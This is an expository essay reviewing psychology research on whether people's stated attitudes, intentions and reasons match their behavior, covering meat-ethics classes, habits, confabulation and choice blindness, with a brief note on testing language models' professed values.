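Cokelet and Singer expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because he had earlier found that ethics professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but reported eating it about as often.

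Schwitzgebel was wrong. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff meant to leave out small snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Many students had apparently cut down a little, but hardly anyone became a vegetarian. Of the 133 students with at least five such purchases after the class, only two clearly bought no meat, and one of them had bought none before the class either.

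The assignment was only partly random. In the spring term, students enrolled in paired groups without knowing which topic each would cover, but the researchers could not arrange this in the fall. Vegetarians taught all of the meat groups. As a cleaner test, the researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Only a third of the students used them, and 10% in each group chose a meal without meat. With so few vouchers used, the margin of error was about six percentage points, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

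Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students. This time everyone studied meat ethics, about half of them saw the film in class, and most of the teachers ate meat. The comparison group consisted of 226 students who were not taking the courses, so the researchers did not assign people at random to study the topic or not. The table combines the two studies:

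| Students | Purchases with meat before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, meat ethics | 52% | 45% |
| 2020, charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2023, meat ethics with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2023, meat ethics without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2023, not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

The small fall without the film could be due to chance, but when the researchers included cheaper purchases, the fall was larger, from 30% to 25%, and barely statistically significant. Receipts were available for only 113 of the students taking the courses, too few to show reliably whether the film made a difference. Students cut down by similar amounts whether or not their teachers were vegetarian.

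It is less clear that the students bought less meat because they had changed their minds. In the 2020 study, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The gap was much smaller for plans, with 42% of the meat groups and 37% of the charity groups saying they planned to choose vegetarian or non-factory-farmed food when they could. These plans correlated only −.22 with the share of a student's later purchases that contained meat, and the moral opinion correlated −.13.

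By a rough calculation, changed plans explain little of the drop in meat purchases. The difference in plans was d = 0.16. If the whole correlation of .22 were causal, that difference would reduce purchases by about 0.04 of a standard deviation. The actual reduction, converted to the same scale, was about 0.15. A single question measures a plan imperfectly, and this one would have missed students who meant only to cut down. Still, Schwitzgebel and colleagues are right to consider other routes. Some students may have found ham less appetizing after reading about pigs, or followed the example of a teacher they liked.

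The results for the film raise the same doubt. In the 2023 study, students who saw it were no more likely than the others to condemn eating factory-farmed meat (51% against 56%), although their purchases seemed to change more. If the difference in purchases is real, the film affected what students bought without affecting what they said they believed.

The students' conduct also fell well short of their plans. In the 2023 study, some agreed to eat no factory-farmed meat for at least the next month, or to eat it at most once a week if they found that too difficult. Meat was still in 32% of their later purchases of $4.99 or more, compared with 47% for the students who did not agree. Students seemed to do better with a much shorter commitment. At the end of class, 39% anonymously pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and about three-quarters of those who later reported having pledged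 said they had kept the pledge. However, nobody checked those reports against receipts, and it is much easier to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day than for a month.

The 2020 study found no sign that the effect faded over several weeks. But in an experiment that Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe, Jalil and colleagues followed 215 economics students for a full academic year after a class on the climate and health effects of meat. The share of their meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by year's end. Researchers who track behavior for only a month may therefore mistake a temporary change for a lasting one.

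### Asking about an intention can change behavior

Asking people about their intentions can change their behavior, even when no one tries to persuade them. Psychologists call this the question–behavior effect. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 tests and found a smaller average effect, d = 0.24. An effect of that size would raise a rate of 14% to about 20%.

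Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why a question can change behavior. It may bring a person's attitude to mind, making it more likely to guide what she does. It may remind her of the difference between what she should do and what she has done, and she may act to relieve the discomfort. Or imagining the act in order to answer may make it easier to do later. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of these. The first also doesn't easily explain why, in one study, the effect lasted for up to a year, long after people would have stopped thinking about the attitude. The effect was larger for socially desirable acts, for easy ones and among students.

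In some studies, people with unfavorable attitudes became less likely to act after answering the question, so asking can bring behavior closer to what people already think. Nearly all the correlations between human attitudes and behavior come from people a researcher had just questioned, and these may therefore be somewhat higher than they would be for people nobody had asked. Experiments on intention avoid part of this problem when both groups answer the same questions, because the effect of asking then largely cancels out.

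### If-then plans

People can also become more likely to carry out an intention without wanting the outcome more. An "implementation intention", or if-then plan, specifies an opportunity and what the person will do when it comes. Nora's "I'll order the vegetable curry on Friday" becomes "If I reach the canteen counter on Friday, then I'll ask for the curry."

In a 1999 experiment that Prestwich and colleagues describe, Henk Aarts and colleagues told people that they could collect a coupon from a nearby room. Half of them planned how they would collect it, and the other half planned how they would spend it. Of those who planned the collection, 80% picked up the coupon, compared with 50% of the others. Since the researchers had divided them at random, the two groups presumably wanted the coupon equally, so planning how to collect it seems to have made the difference for about 30 people in every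 100.

Before they could collect the coupon, all the participants did a word recognition task. Those who had planned the collection recognized words for things on the way to the room, such as "corridor", faster than the others did. This faster recognition helped explain why more of them picked up the coupon. The plan had apparently made them readier to notice the moment to act. Other experiments suggest that a plan also makes the response quicker and less effortful once that moment comes.

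*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) reviews the research on such plans. Prestwich and colleagues cite it as evidence that planning makes people substantially more likely to act on their intentions. Gollwitzer and Sheeran helped write both works and did much of the original research, so this is not an independent assessment. Still, the coupon result is hard to explain if people fail to act only because they do not care enough.

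Plans are an obvious remedy for forgetting, but they may be less suitable when someone has put an intention aside for something that matters more to her. In one study, 45% of the people who had failed to exercise as they intended said they had been too busy. Some may have needed a plan, while others may have reasonably decided to finish their work. Only the first group failed to do what they still wanted to do, but a record of missed sessions doesn't show who belongs to which group.

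Prestwich and colleagues describe if-then plans as handing control of an act to a cue. Seeing the counter should prompt Nora to ask for the curry before she starts weighing it against the burger. A habit works in much the same way but takes many repetitions to build, while a plan takes one deliberate decision.

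## Separating intention from habit and past behavior

If Nora asks for the curry every Friday for a year, the sight of the counter may eventually be enough to make her order it, without a plan or a decision. People who carry out a routine intention like this might have done the same thing without it, so researchers have to separate the effect of the intention from that of habit.

### How a setting comes to trigger an act

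People usually start repeating an act because it gets them something they want. If they keep doing it in the same place, they come to associate the place with the act. According to *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011), noticing the place then brings the act to mind and may also make the alternatives harder to think of. People tend to do what has come to mind, and they may mistake it for their own choice (Neal, Wood and Drolet, 2013).

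Wood and Neal (2007) mention that a habit's cue can be a place, finishing the act that usually comes before it, or meeting a person who is usually there. Nora's cue could be the counter, picking up a tray, or the colleague she always queues with.

Neal and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed habitual runners words for the places where they ran, such as "gym" or "forest", too briefly for them to notice. These words made running come to mind more easily. Words for the runners' goals had no such effect, although those goals had presumably led them to start running.

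Research on animals also shows that an act can continue after it stops serving its purpose. An animal that has pressed a lever for food many times will keep pressing after it is full, or after it learns to associate the food with a toxin. Researchers can therefore test for habit by making the outcome less attractive and seeing whether the act continues.

### Past behavior compared with intention

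Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, pooled 64 studies that had asked people how often they had done something in the past. Overall, past behavior correlated .39 with later behavior, slightly more than attitudes did (.33) but less than intentions did (.54), so it is not always the best predictor.

The results differed sharply between frequent and infrequent behaviors. People can, for example, wear a seat belt, go to class or drink milk every day or week in much the same setting. They give blood, vote or get a flu shot only once or twice a year, in less predictable settings.

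| | Frequent acts in stable settings (8 studies) | Rare acts in changing settings (6 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of past with later behavior | .64 | .37 |
| Correlation of intention with later behavior | .59 | .67 |
| Correlation of past behavior with intention | .70 | .40 |
| Weight of past behavior | .45 | .12 |
| Weight of intention | .27 | .62 |

A weight of .45 for past behavior means that if two people have the same intention, but one scores one standard deviation higher on past behavior, her later behavior will be .45 of a standard deviation higher on average. Past behavior had more weight than intention for frequent acts, but intention had about five times the weight of past behavior for rare acts.

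Past behavior and intention together predict frequent acts no better than rare ones, explaining about 45% of the variance in each. Intention alone also predicts both kinds of act fairly well. When the two are combined, intention has a low weight for frequent acts mainly because people's intentions are so similar to their past behavior. If a researcher already knows how often someone goes to church, asking whether he intends to go next Sunday adds little.

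Part of the similarity between intention and past behavior may come from people inferring their intentions from what they have done. Past behavior correlated .64 with intention in the studies that asked about past behavior first, and .41 in the studies that asked about intention first. So when people say they intend to do something routine, they may partly be reporting what they usually do.

Only 14 studies contributed to the table. People also tend to do frequent acts in stable settings, so frequency and stability are hard to tell apart. Ouellette tried to separate them in a study of 141 students. She asked what they always did before watching television or recycling, and treated two or more regular steps as a sign of a stable setting. Past behavior predicted later behavior among students with a stable setting, and intention did not, while the reverse was true among students with no regular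 steps. But only nine students had a stable setting for recycling, too few to show much.

### Measuring habit more directly

Past behavior is a crude measure of habit, because a person can do something every day and still decide to do it each time. *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023) pooled 267 studies of 107,813 people that measured habit in other ways. Most used questionnaires about whether people did something automatically. Some multiplied how often people performed the behavior by how stable the setting was, and others asked people to respond as quickly as they could to an imagined situation, such as a trip to the shops.

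When Hagger and colleagues used intention and habit together to predict behavior, intention had a weight of .32 and habit .25. When they added past behavior, it had the largest weight, at .33, while intention fell to .22 and habit to .12.

Measured habit accounted for little of past behavior's effect on later behavior. The total effect was .49, of which .33 was direct, .10 ran through intention and .06 ran through habit. Hagger and colleagues describe habit's share as about a quarter, but .06 is about an eighth of .49. Either the questionnaires fail to capture much of habit's effect, or past behavior predicts later behavior largely for other reasons.

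As in Ouellette and Wood's review, habit mattered more for acts that people can repeat often in a stable setting (.26, against .18 for other acts). But intention had about the same weight for those acts (.30) as for the others (.31). Hagger and colleagues suggest that each study mixed people who had formed the habit with people who had not, which would blur the difference between the two kinds of act.

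The two reviews also held different things constant, past behavior in Ouellette and Wood's and habit scores in Hagger's. For frequent acts, past behavior correlated .70 with intention, while habit scores correlated only .41. Holding past behavior constant therefore removes much more of intention's predictive power. Both reviews support the claim that habit helps predict behavior beyond what intention predicts. The claim that intention matters less once an act becomes routine has weaker support, because the effect appears only when past behavior is used as the measure of habit.

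Hagger also compared self-reported behavior with behavior measured in other ways, which matters for anyone who plans to record conduct instead of asking about it. Intention had a weight of .29 for self-reported behavior but .18 for behavior measured in other ways. Habit's weight was almost the same for both (.22 and .23).

### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely two things vary together when a third is held constant. To hold past behavior constant, researchers predict each person's intention from her past behavior and subtract the prediction from her actual intention. They do the same for her later behavior and correlate the two sets of differences. The result shows whether people who intend to do more than their past behavior predicts also go on to do more than it predicts.

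Researchers can calculate it from three ordinary correlations. Let I be intention, B later behavior and P past behavior:

partial r = (r_IB − r_IP × r_PB) / √((1 − r_IP²)(1 − r_PB²))

Suppose intention correlates .42 with later behavior, and past behavior correlates .50 with each of them. Then:

(.42 − .50 × .50) / √((1 − .25)(1 − .25)) = .17 / .75 ≈ .23

Intention alone explains 18% of the variance in behavior, but only about 5% (.23 squared) of the variance that past behavior leaves unexplained.

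Applying the formula to Ouellette and Wood's figures reduces the correlation between intention and behavior from .67 to .61 for rare acts, and from .59 to .26 for frequent ones. So if we already know how someone has behaved in the past, her stated intention to give blood helps us predict what she will do far more than her stated intention to wear a seat belt does, even though the original correlations are similar.

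Conner and Norman report pooled results very close to the invented example. Holding past behavior constant reduced the average correlation with later behavior from .42 to .22 for intentions, and from .30 to .14 for attitudes. When they also held intention constant, the correlation for attitudes was .04, which chance could easily explain. The drop varied with the behavior. The correlation for intentions fell from .45 to .38 for condom use, but from .42 to .18 for exercise. Only about half of the studies measured past behavior, so some of the drop may come from comparing different sets of studies.

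Conner and Norman call the partial correlation of .22 a medium to large effect, which is generous. They count .15 as medium and .35 as large, but the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed those thresholds for a different statistic, f², which is the explained variance divided by the unexplained variance. A partial correlation of .22 gives an f² of about .05, which is closer to Cohen's threshold for a small effect (.02) than to his threshold for a medium one (.15).

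### Stale popcorn

These correlations can't show that habit ever makes people act against what they currently want. Neal and colleagues tested this with free popcorn. They recruited 98 people at a campus cinema just before a film, randomly gave each person a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old, and showed them 15 minutes of trailers. Afterwards they weighed the leftovers and asked how often each person ate popcorn at the cinema. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room.

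People disliked the stale popcorn whether or not they usually ate popcorn at the cinema. The table shows how much less of it they ate than of the fresh popcorn, in percentage points of the box:

| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | In the cinema | In the meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 |

In the cinema, people with a strong habit ate about 63% of the box of popcorn, and the difference between stale and fresh could have been due to chance. In the meeting room, people with an equally strong habit ate much less of the stale popcorn. Their dislike of it seems to have affected how much they ate only when the setting did not prompt them to eat.

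Neal and colleagues' data do not establish their conclusion that people with strong habits ate as much stale popcorn as fresh. The 10-point difference between the two has a margin of error of about 14 points, so these people may have eaten considerably less of the stale popcorn. The researchers also did not assign people at random to the cinema or the meeting room. They recruited the meeting-room group with flyers, and people who answer a flyer may differ from people on their way to a film.

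A second experiment avoided that problem by keeping everyone in the cinema and having some people eat with the hand they did not normally use. USC, where Neal and Wood worked, reported that even people with strong habits then ate much less stale popcorn than fresh. The setting and the popcorn were the same whichever hand people used, so using the other hand had apparently interrupted the habit and let people act on their preferences.

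Together, the two experiments are good evidence that habit can override a mild preference, at least for a quarter of an hour. But disliking stale popcorn is very different from thinking that something is wrong. Someone who morally objected to an ingredient in the popcorn might have stopped eating as soon as she learned it was there.

### Ajzen's objection

Ajzen, who developed the theory of planned behavior, does not accept that past behavior explains later behavior. In 1987 he pointed out that saying someone arrives on time because she tends to be punctual explains little, since being punctual just means arriving on time. We can tell from her record that something makes her punctual, but not what it is.

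Ajzen's theory of planned behavior implies that past behavior should not improve predictions of later behavior once researchers know people's intentions and how much control they think they have. Ji and Wood (2007) quote him as saying so in 2002. But in Ouellette and Wood's review, 11 of the 13 studies that reported the relevant analysis found that past behavior still predicted later behavior after allowing for intention.

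Ajzen offered two explanations in 2002. One is that whatever influenced people before may still be influencing them. If the canteen has always served a good curry, Nora's past orders predict her future ones because the curry is still good, even if she has no habit of ordering it.

Ouellette and Wood argue that past behavior predicts future behavior best in stable settings because those settings trigger habits. But a stable setting also keeps prices, menus and bus timetables the same, which would make people's behavior consistent even if they decided afresh every time. Correlations can't separate these explanations. The experiment in which people used their other hand separates them better, because it interrupted the routine and left nearly everything else unchanged.

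Ajzen's other explanation is shared measurement error. Researchers usually ask about past and later behavior with the same question, and someone who exaggerates her exercise in March will probably exaggerate it again in June. This makes the two reports agree more closely than the behavior itself did. Suppose that, in the worked example, the true correlation between past and later behavior was .35, and shared errors raised it to .50. With .35 in the formula, the partial correlation for intention is .30 instead of .23. Conner and Norman also warn that holding past behavior constant may lead researchers to underestimate the effect of attitudes. But exaggeration can also inflate the correlation between intentions and reported behavior, so correcting only the correlation between past and later behavior would bias the result toward intention.

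### When past behavior is itself a result of the intention

Even with perfect measurement, holding past behavior constant can hide part of an intention's effect. Suppose that people's intentions never change. They correlate .42 with behavior last month and .42 with behavior this month, and both correlations are entirely causal. Other steady influences, such as the canteen's menu, bring the correlation between the two months' behavior to .50. The partial correlation between intention and this month's behavior is then:

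(.42 − .42 × .50) / √((1 − .42²)(1 − .50²)) ≈ .27

The correlation has fallen from .42 to .27, although intention influences behavior just as much as before. Among people with the same record last month, those with weaker intentions must have had more help from their circumstances. They still have that help this month, and it partly makes up for their weaker intentions, so intention looks less important than it is.

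A drop roughly as large as Conner and Norman's, from .42 to .22, could occur even if habit had no effect, so their result does not show that half of the apparent influence of intentions was really habit. The partial correlation is most useful for predicting whether people will depart from their usual behavior. The experiments that changed people's intentions are a better guide to how much intentions influence behavior.

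An earlier decision can also keep affecting someone through habit. Ouellette and Wood reject the idea that automatic acts must be unintentional. Driving and exercise, for example, are often both automatic and intentional. With practice, people stop forming an intention for each step and keep only the general aim. A child learning to use a telephone thinks about holding the receiver to her ear, while an adult thinks about who is calling.

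Some habits have no such aim behind them. Ouellette and Wood give the example of someone who buys doughnuts from the office vending machine every morning because it is easy, but who never thought doughnuts were a good breakfast. Other habits began with a good reason that no longer applies.

In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) studied how often habits match intentions. Six times a day for a week, they asked 105 people in Britain and Australia what they were doing, whether habit had prompted them to start, whether they were doing it in a habitual way, and whether it was what they intended. Someone might deliberately decide to drive to a new restaurant, for example, but still change gear out of habit.

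By these reports, habit prompted 65% of the acts, people carried out 88% in a habitual way, and 76% matched their intentions. So at least 41% of all acts (65 + 76 − 100) were both prompted by habit and intended, which is nearly two-thirds of the acts that habit prompted. This suggests that habit mostly leads people to do what they intend in everyday life.

People may have overstated the agreement. "Yes" is the natural answer when people are prompted on their phones to report whether they intend to be doing what they are doing, and Ouellette and Wood doubt that people can tell which of their acts are automatic. Still, even if the true agreement is much lower, it would be a mistake to treat every habitual act as independent of a person's values.

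### How to treat habits that a value helped to form

Nora and her colleague Tom both say that eating meat is wrong, and both order the vegetable curry on Fridays without thinking about it. Nora grew up in a vegetarian family and has always eaten this way. Tom ate meat until he was thirty, when he read an argument against it and made himself change. Their answers and lunches are identical, so a correlation between attitude and behavior cannot distinguish them. An analysis that controls for past lunches would show no effect of either person's conviction, even though Tom's conviction is the reason he has the habit.

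A fair test should therefore look at how the habit began. Tom's conviction came before his change of diet, and he found the change hard at first, which is good evidence that the conviction helped to cause it. But this does not show that the conviction still influences what he eats. Tom might have stopped caring about animals years ago and kept ordering the curry out of habit.

A conflict between Tom's habit and his conviction should make it clearer whether the conviction still matters. Suppose the canteen starts making the curry with chicken stock and puts up a notice. If Tom reads the notice and changes his order, his conviction still governs what he eats, even though he hadn't thought about it for months. If he reads it and keeps ordering the curry, he is more like the people who kept eating stale popcorn. A single slip wouldn't be strong evidence, because overriding a habit takes continued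 effort and he may simply have forgotten. Ordering the curry for a month after a reminder would be strong evidence that his conviction no longer governs what he eats.

A new setting can also help separate intention from habit. Neal and colleagues report that people who move house, leaving their old cues behind, seem freer to act on their goals. If Tom changes jobs and looks for the vegetarian dish in an unfamiliar canteen, the old counter can't be prompting him. But he may simply have come to like vegetables, so the best test is a canteen where the vegetarian dish tastes worse than everything else.

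Language models raise the same problem, because a model's candid answers to familiar questions may be a trained default that does not depend on the value it professes. Researchers would learn more from unfamiliar tasks and from tasks in which the usual response would mislead someone. A developer can also omit training on that value from another copy of the model, to test whether that training produced the candor.

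Researchers should also treat habit the same way for models and people when comparing them. The human correlations of .42 for intentions and .30 for attitudes include what people did out of habit. If researchers subtract a model's default behavior before measuring how well its statements predict what it does, they should compare the result with the human figures of .22 for intentions and .14 for attitudes.

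## Checking whether the reasons people give are the ones that moved them

If a colleague asks Tom why he ordered the curry, he may say that he doesn't want animals to suffer. That was his reason for giving up meat years ago, but today he may have ordered out of habit. His answer would then be a confabulation, a reason someone sincerely gives for an act it didn't cause. An endorsement governs behavior only if it is one of the real reasons for that behavior, so researchers need a way to check answers like Tom's.

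Asking someone again why he did something won't help much, because he would be relying on the same knowledge of himself. Experimenters instead introduce something that influences what people do, and then see whether people mention it when they explain themselves. If they don't, their explanation is at least incomplete.

### Causes that people leave out

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 psychology students memorize word pairs and then do a word association task. Eight of the pairs were each meant to prompt a particular answer. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were expected to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, on average from 10% to 20%.

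Nisbett and Wilson then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could recall nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never mentioned a pair as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mothers used it, or they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. These reports were poor evidence of awareness, because for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported one as the pair could have influenced.

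The doubling also means that about half of the students who said "Tide" after learning the pair would have said it anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may have been the complete explanation. Even a student influenced by the pair might not have thought of Tide if his mother had used another brand. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their hidden causes may often have been necessary but not sufficient, so people could be right to name something else as more important.

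In a well-known study, researchers asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments on helping have more to do with people's values than the studies of stockings and detergents do. They found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Nisbett and Wilson report that Latané and Darley asked their participants in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants kept saying no. Someone who didn't help may sincerely believe she stayed in her seat because the cries didn't sound serious.

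Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behavior much as they would explain a stranger's, by picking a cause that seems plausible. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a job applicant's file and varying five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated .94 with the real effects for her intelligence, −.31 for how much they liked her, and close to zero for how sympathetic and how flexible they thought she was. People who had never seen the file and only guessed how such details would affect someone were about as accurate on every rating.

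This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation rests on only five details, so the −.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −.94 to .79. The researchers also compared average reports with average effects, so they could not tell whether each woman knew how her own reactions differed from other women's.

Critics have also objected to the comparison with outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to credit people with awareness only when their reports were more accurate than an outsider's guess. But if Nora pushes away a bowl of soup because it contains bacon, everyone at the table can guess why, and she may still know her reason directly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the comparison confounds the test, and that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively.

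*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises the main philosophical objection, that the usual reading of the stocking study confuses the causes of a decision with the decision process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the four pairs and that the last one seemed best, without knowing why it seemed best. This objection is fair, and it limits what the study shows about introspection. But a shopper who says she chose the last pair for its finer knit is still wrong, since the knit was the same in all four.

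### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that some people in a group had overlooked a cause, but usually not which people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals. They told 120 people that they were studying facial attractiveness, and used a card trick:

1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women, with a second card hidden behind each.
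2. The participant points to the face she finds more attractive.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides a card across the table to her. It shows the face she rejected.
4. She picks up the card and explains why she chose that face.

Each person saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter switched three of them. Of 354 switches, participants noticed only 46 (13%) at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something, they caught at most 26%. They noticed more when they could look for as long as they liked, but were no better with dissimilar faces than with similar ones. When the researchers described such a trick to those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted it. Johansson and colleagues call the effect "choice blindness".

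The participants defended the faces they had rejected as confidently, and in as much detail, as the faces they had chosen. Some named a feature that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. A few praised something found only in their original choice, such as the smile of a woman when the face now in front of them was not smiling, so they were apparently still giving their real reasons after the switch.

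The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that people can give a false reason fluently and without noticing, but not how often they do so when nobody is deceiving them. It therefore can't establish the radical reading the researchers mention, on which confabulation is the norm and a truthful report is what needs arguing for. The participants had been tricked about which face they had chosen, a mistake people rarely make about everyday choices. If a woman believes the card in her hand shows the face she chose and describes what is attractive about it, her main error is about what she did, and the false reason follows from it.

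### Arguing for the opposite opinion

People may not care much which stranger is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

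The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to the participants' unchanged ratings. A woman who had strongly agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

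Participants corrected 47% of the reversals or said afterwards that they had seemed wrong. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. They agreed unanimously that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their own answer at least once.

Indifference explains only part of this. People were more likely to correct a reversal if their original answer was strong, but they still accepted almost a third of reversals when that answer was at the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals. Ordinary inconsistency doesn't seem to be enough to explain the results either. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should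 get a kidney. Without any trickery, people changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case was difficult.

People may hold a real opinion even if they will defend the opposite a few minutes later. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude otherwise, because that would mean about half of their participants had no real opinion on some of the most prominent moral questions in the country. A person may also have considered arguments on both sides and be able to give either when prompted. But the results make it risky to treat a fluent justification as proof that someone holds a view.

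### How a false answer changes later ones

The people in the park learned about the trick almost at once. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested what would happen if participants weren't told for a week. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants marked their agreement with political proposals on a 100-point scale on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint. Everyone had to read out and confirm the answers they were shown, and half also had to explain them.

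People corrected about half of the altered answers. When they accepted one, they answered the same question on the false side of the scale about 70% of the time a few minutes later. After a week, the figure was 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For unaltered answers, it was 12% and 17%.

Those percentages exaggerate the effect of the trick, because people with weak opinions were more likely to accept a false answer and may have been readier to change their minds anyway. A fairer estimate includes the answers people corrected, since the researchers chose at random which answers to alter. By that estimate, the trick had moved opinions by about 5 points after a week in the first experiment and about 7 in the second.

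Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that giving reasons strengthened the effect of false feedback. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who explained it had moved about 20 points toward it a week later, compared with about 10 for those who only confirmed it. But people who had to explain an answer were also more likely to notice that it was wrong, so those who still accepted it may already have had weaker opinions. When the researchers included the corrected answers, the difference between the two groups was small and could have been due to chance. People who talked for longer about an answer they had accepted also did not move further toward it. The idea that people persuade themselves by inventing reasons is plausible, but these experiments support it less firmly than the finding that false feedback changes opinions.

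False answers can affect memory too. *Self-delivered misinformation* describes an experiment in which 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The researchers then secretly changed some of the answers. When people accepted a change, their later answer moved toward it 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of the answers the researchers had left alone.

There is less evidence about how people act afterward. Strandberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more likely to choose a face after being falsely told that they had chosen it before. Results for voting are mixed. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to suggest that they belonged in the opposite political camp. People detected at most 22% of the changes, and many became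 more open to voting for the other side. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, from Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. People there were also less confident about answers that had been reversed without their noticing, so they may have kept some of their original opinion.

### Moral judgments without reasons

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed that most moral reasoning comes after the judgment it is supposed to support. In his view, people usually sense that something is wrong through a quick, automatic intuition and reason about it later if they have to justify themselves. When they do, they act more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge weighing evidence. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a judgment, but he thought this was rare. He gave a larger role to other people, whose arguments can prompt new intuitions.

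Some of Jonathan Haidt's best-known evidence came from a small, unpublished study he did with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. The researchers told students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, and decide never to do it again. Most students said this was wrong. When students mentioned the risk of birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Some students gave up one reason after another and still insisted that it was wrong, though they couldn't say why. The researchers called this "moral dumbfounding".

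Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in 2015 that the students may have had good reasons. Many people doubt that such an encounter would be harmless, even if the story says it was. Others think that incest is wrong in itself, which is a reason even if the interviewer wants a further one. Once Royzman and his colleagues allowed for both kinds of reason, they found hardly anyone who was truly dumbfounded. One could add that the risk of harm can make an act wrong even when no harm results, as when someone drives home drunk and nobody gets hurt.

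Cillian McHugh and colleagues tested this reply in experiments published in 2020. Agreeing with a principle on a questionnaire does not show that it produced the judgment, so they checked whether people could state the principle themselves and whether they applied it to other cases. Many did not, and when the researchers stopped counting the principle as a reason in those cases, dumbfounding reappeared. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real, but less common than the original study suggested.

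Moral dumbfounding is also weaker evidence for Haidt's theory than it first appears. Results from a story written to defeat every ordinary reason reveal little about how people judge ordinary lies and thefts, where the reasons are easy to find. Choice blindness partly supports the theory and partly counts against it. Hall and colleagues note that their participants' invented arguments fit the idea of reasoning after the fact. But if a gut feeling had produced the original answers, the reversed statements should have felt wrong, and about half of the time they didn't seem to.

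### Crediting a mood for a habit

Tom's explanation of his curry is more ordinary than these cases, since nobody has hidden a card or invented a strange story. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied everyday explanations like his in an online experiment on helping (809 adults) and a study of when 112 American students drank coffee. In both, habit strength predicted what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but people emphasized the inner states when they explained their behavior.

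Offering a reward for accuracy did not correct the mistake, so people were probably not just giving the more flattering answer. They also made the same mistake when explaining what others did, as we would expect from Nisbett and Wilson's theory. Most people see tiredness as a reason for a student to drink coffee, but "she always has one at ten" hardly sounds like a reason.

The results are a reason to doubt Tom when he says that concern for animals led him to choose the curry today, but they are not proof that he is wrong. A strong habit, like past behavior, can predict that someone will drink a cup of coffee without being the cause. And people who misjudge what matters most across a week can still be right about a single occasion.

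### When people do know what moved them

People are much more accurate when asked how they weighed considerations that were in front of them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each feature.

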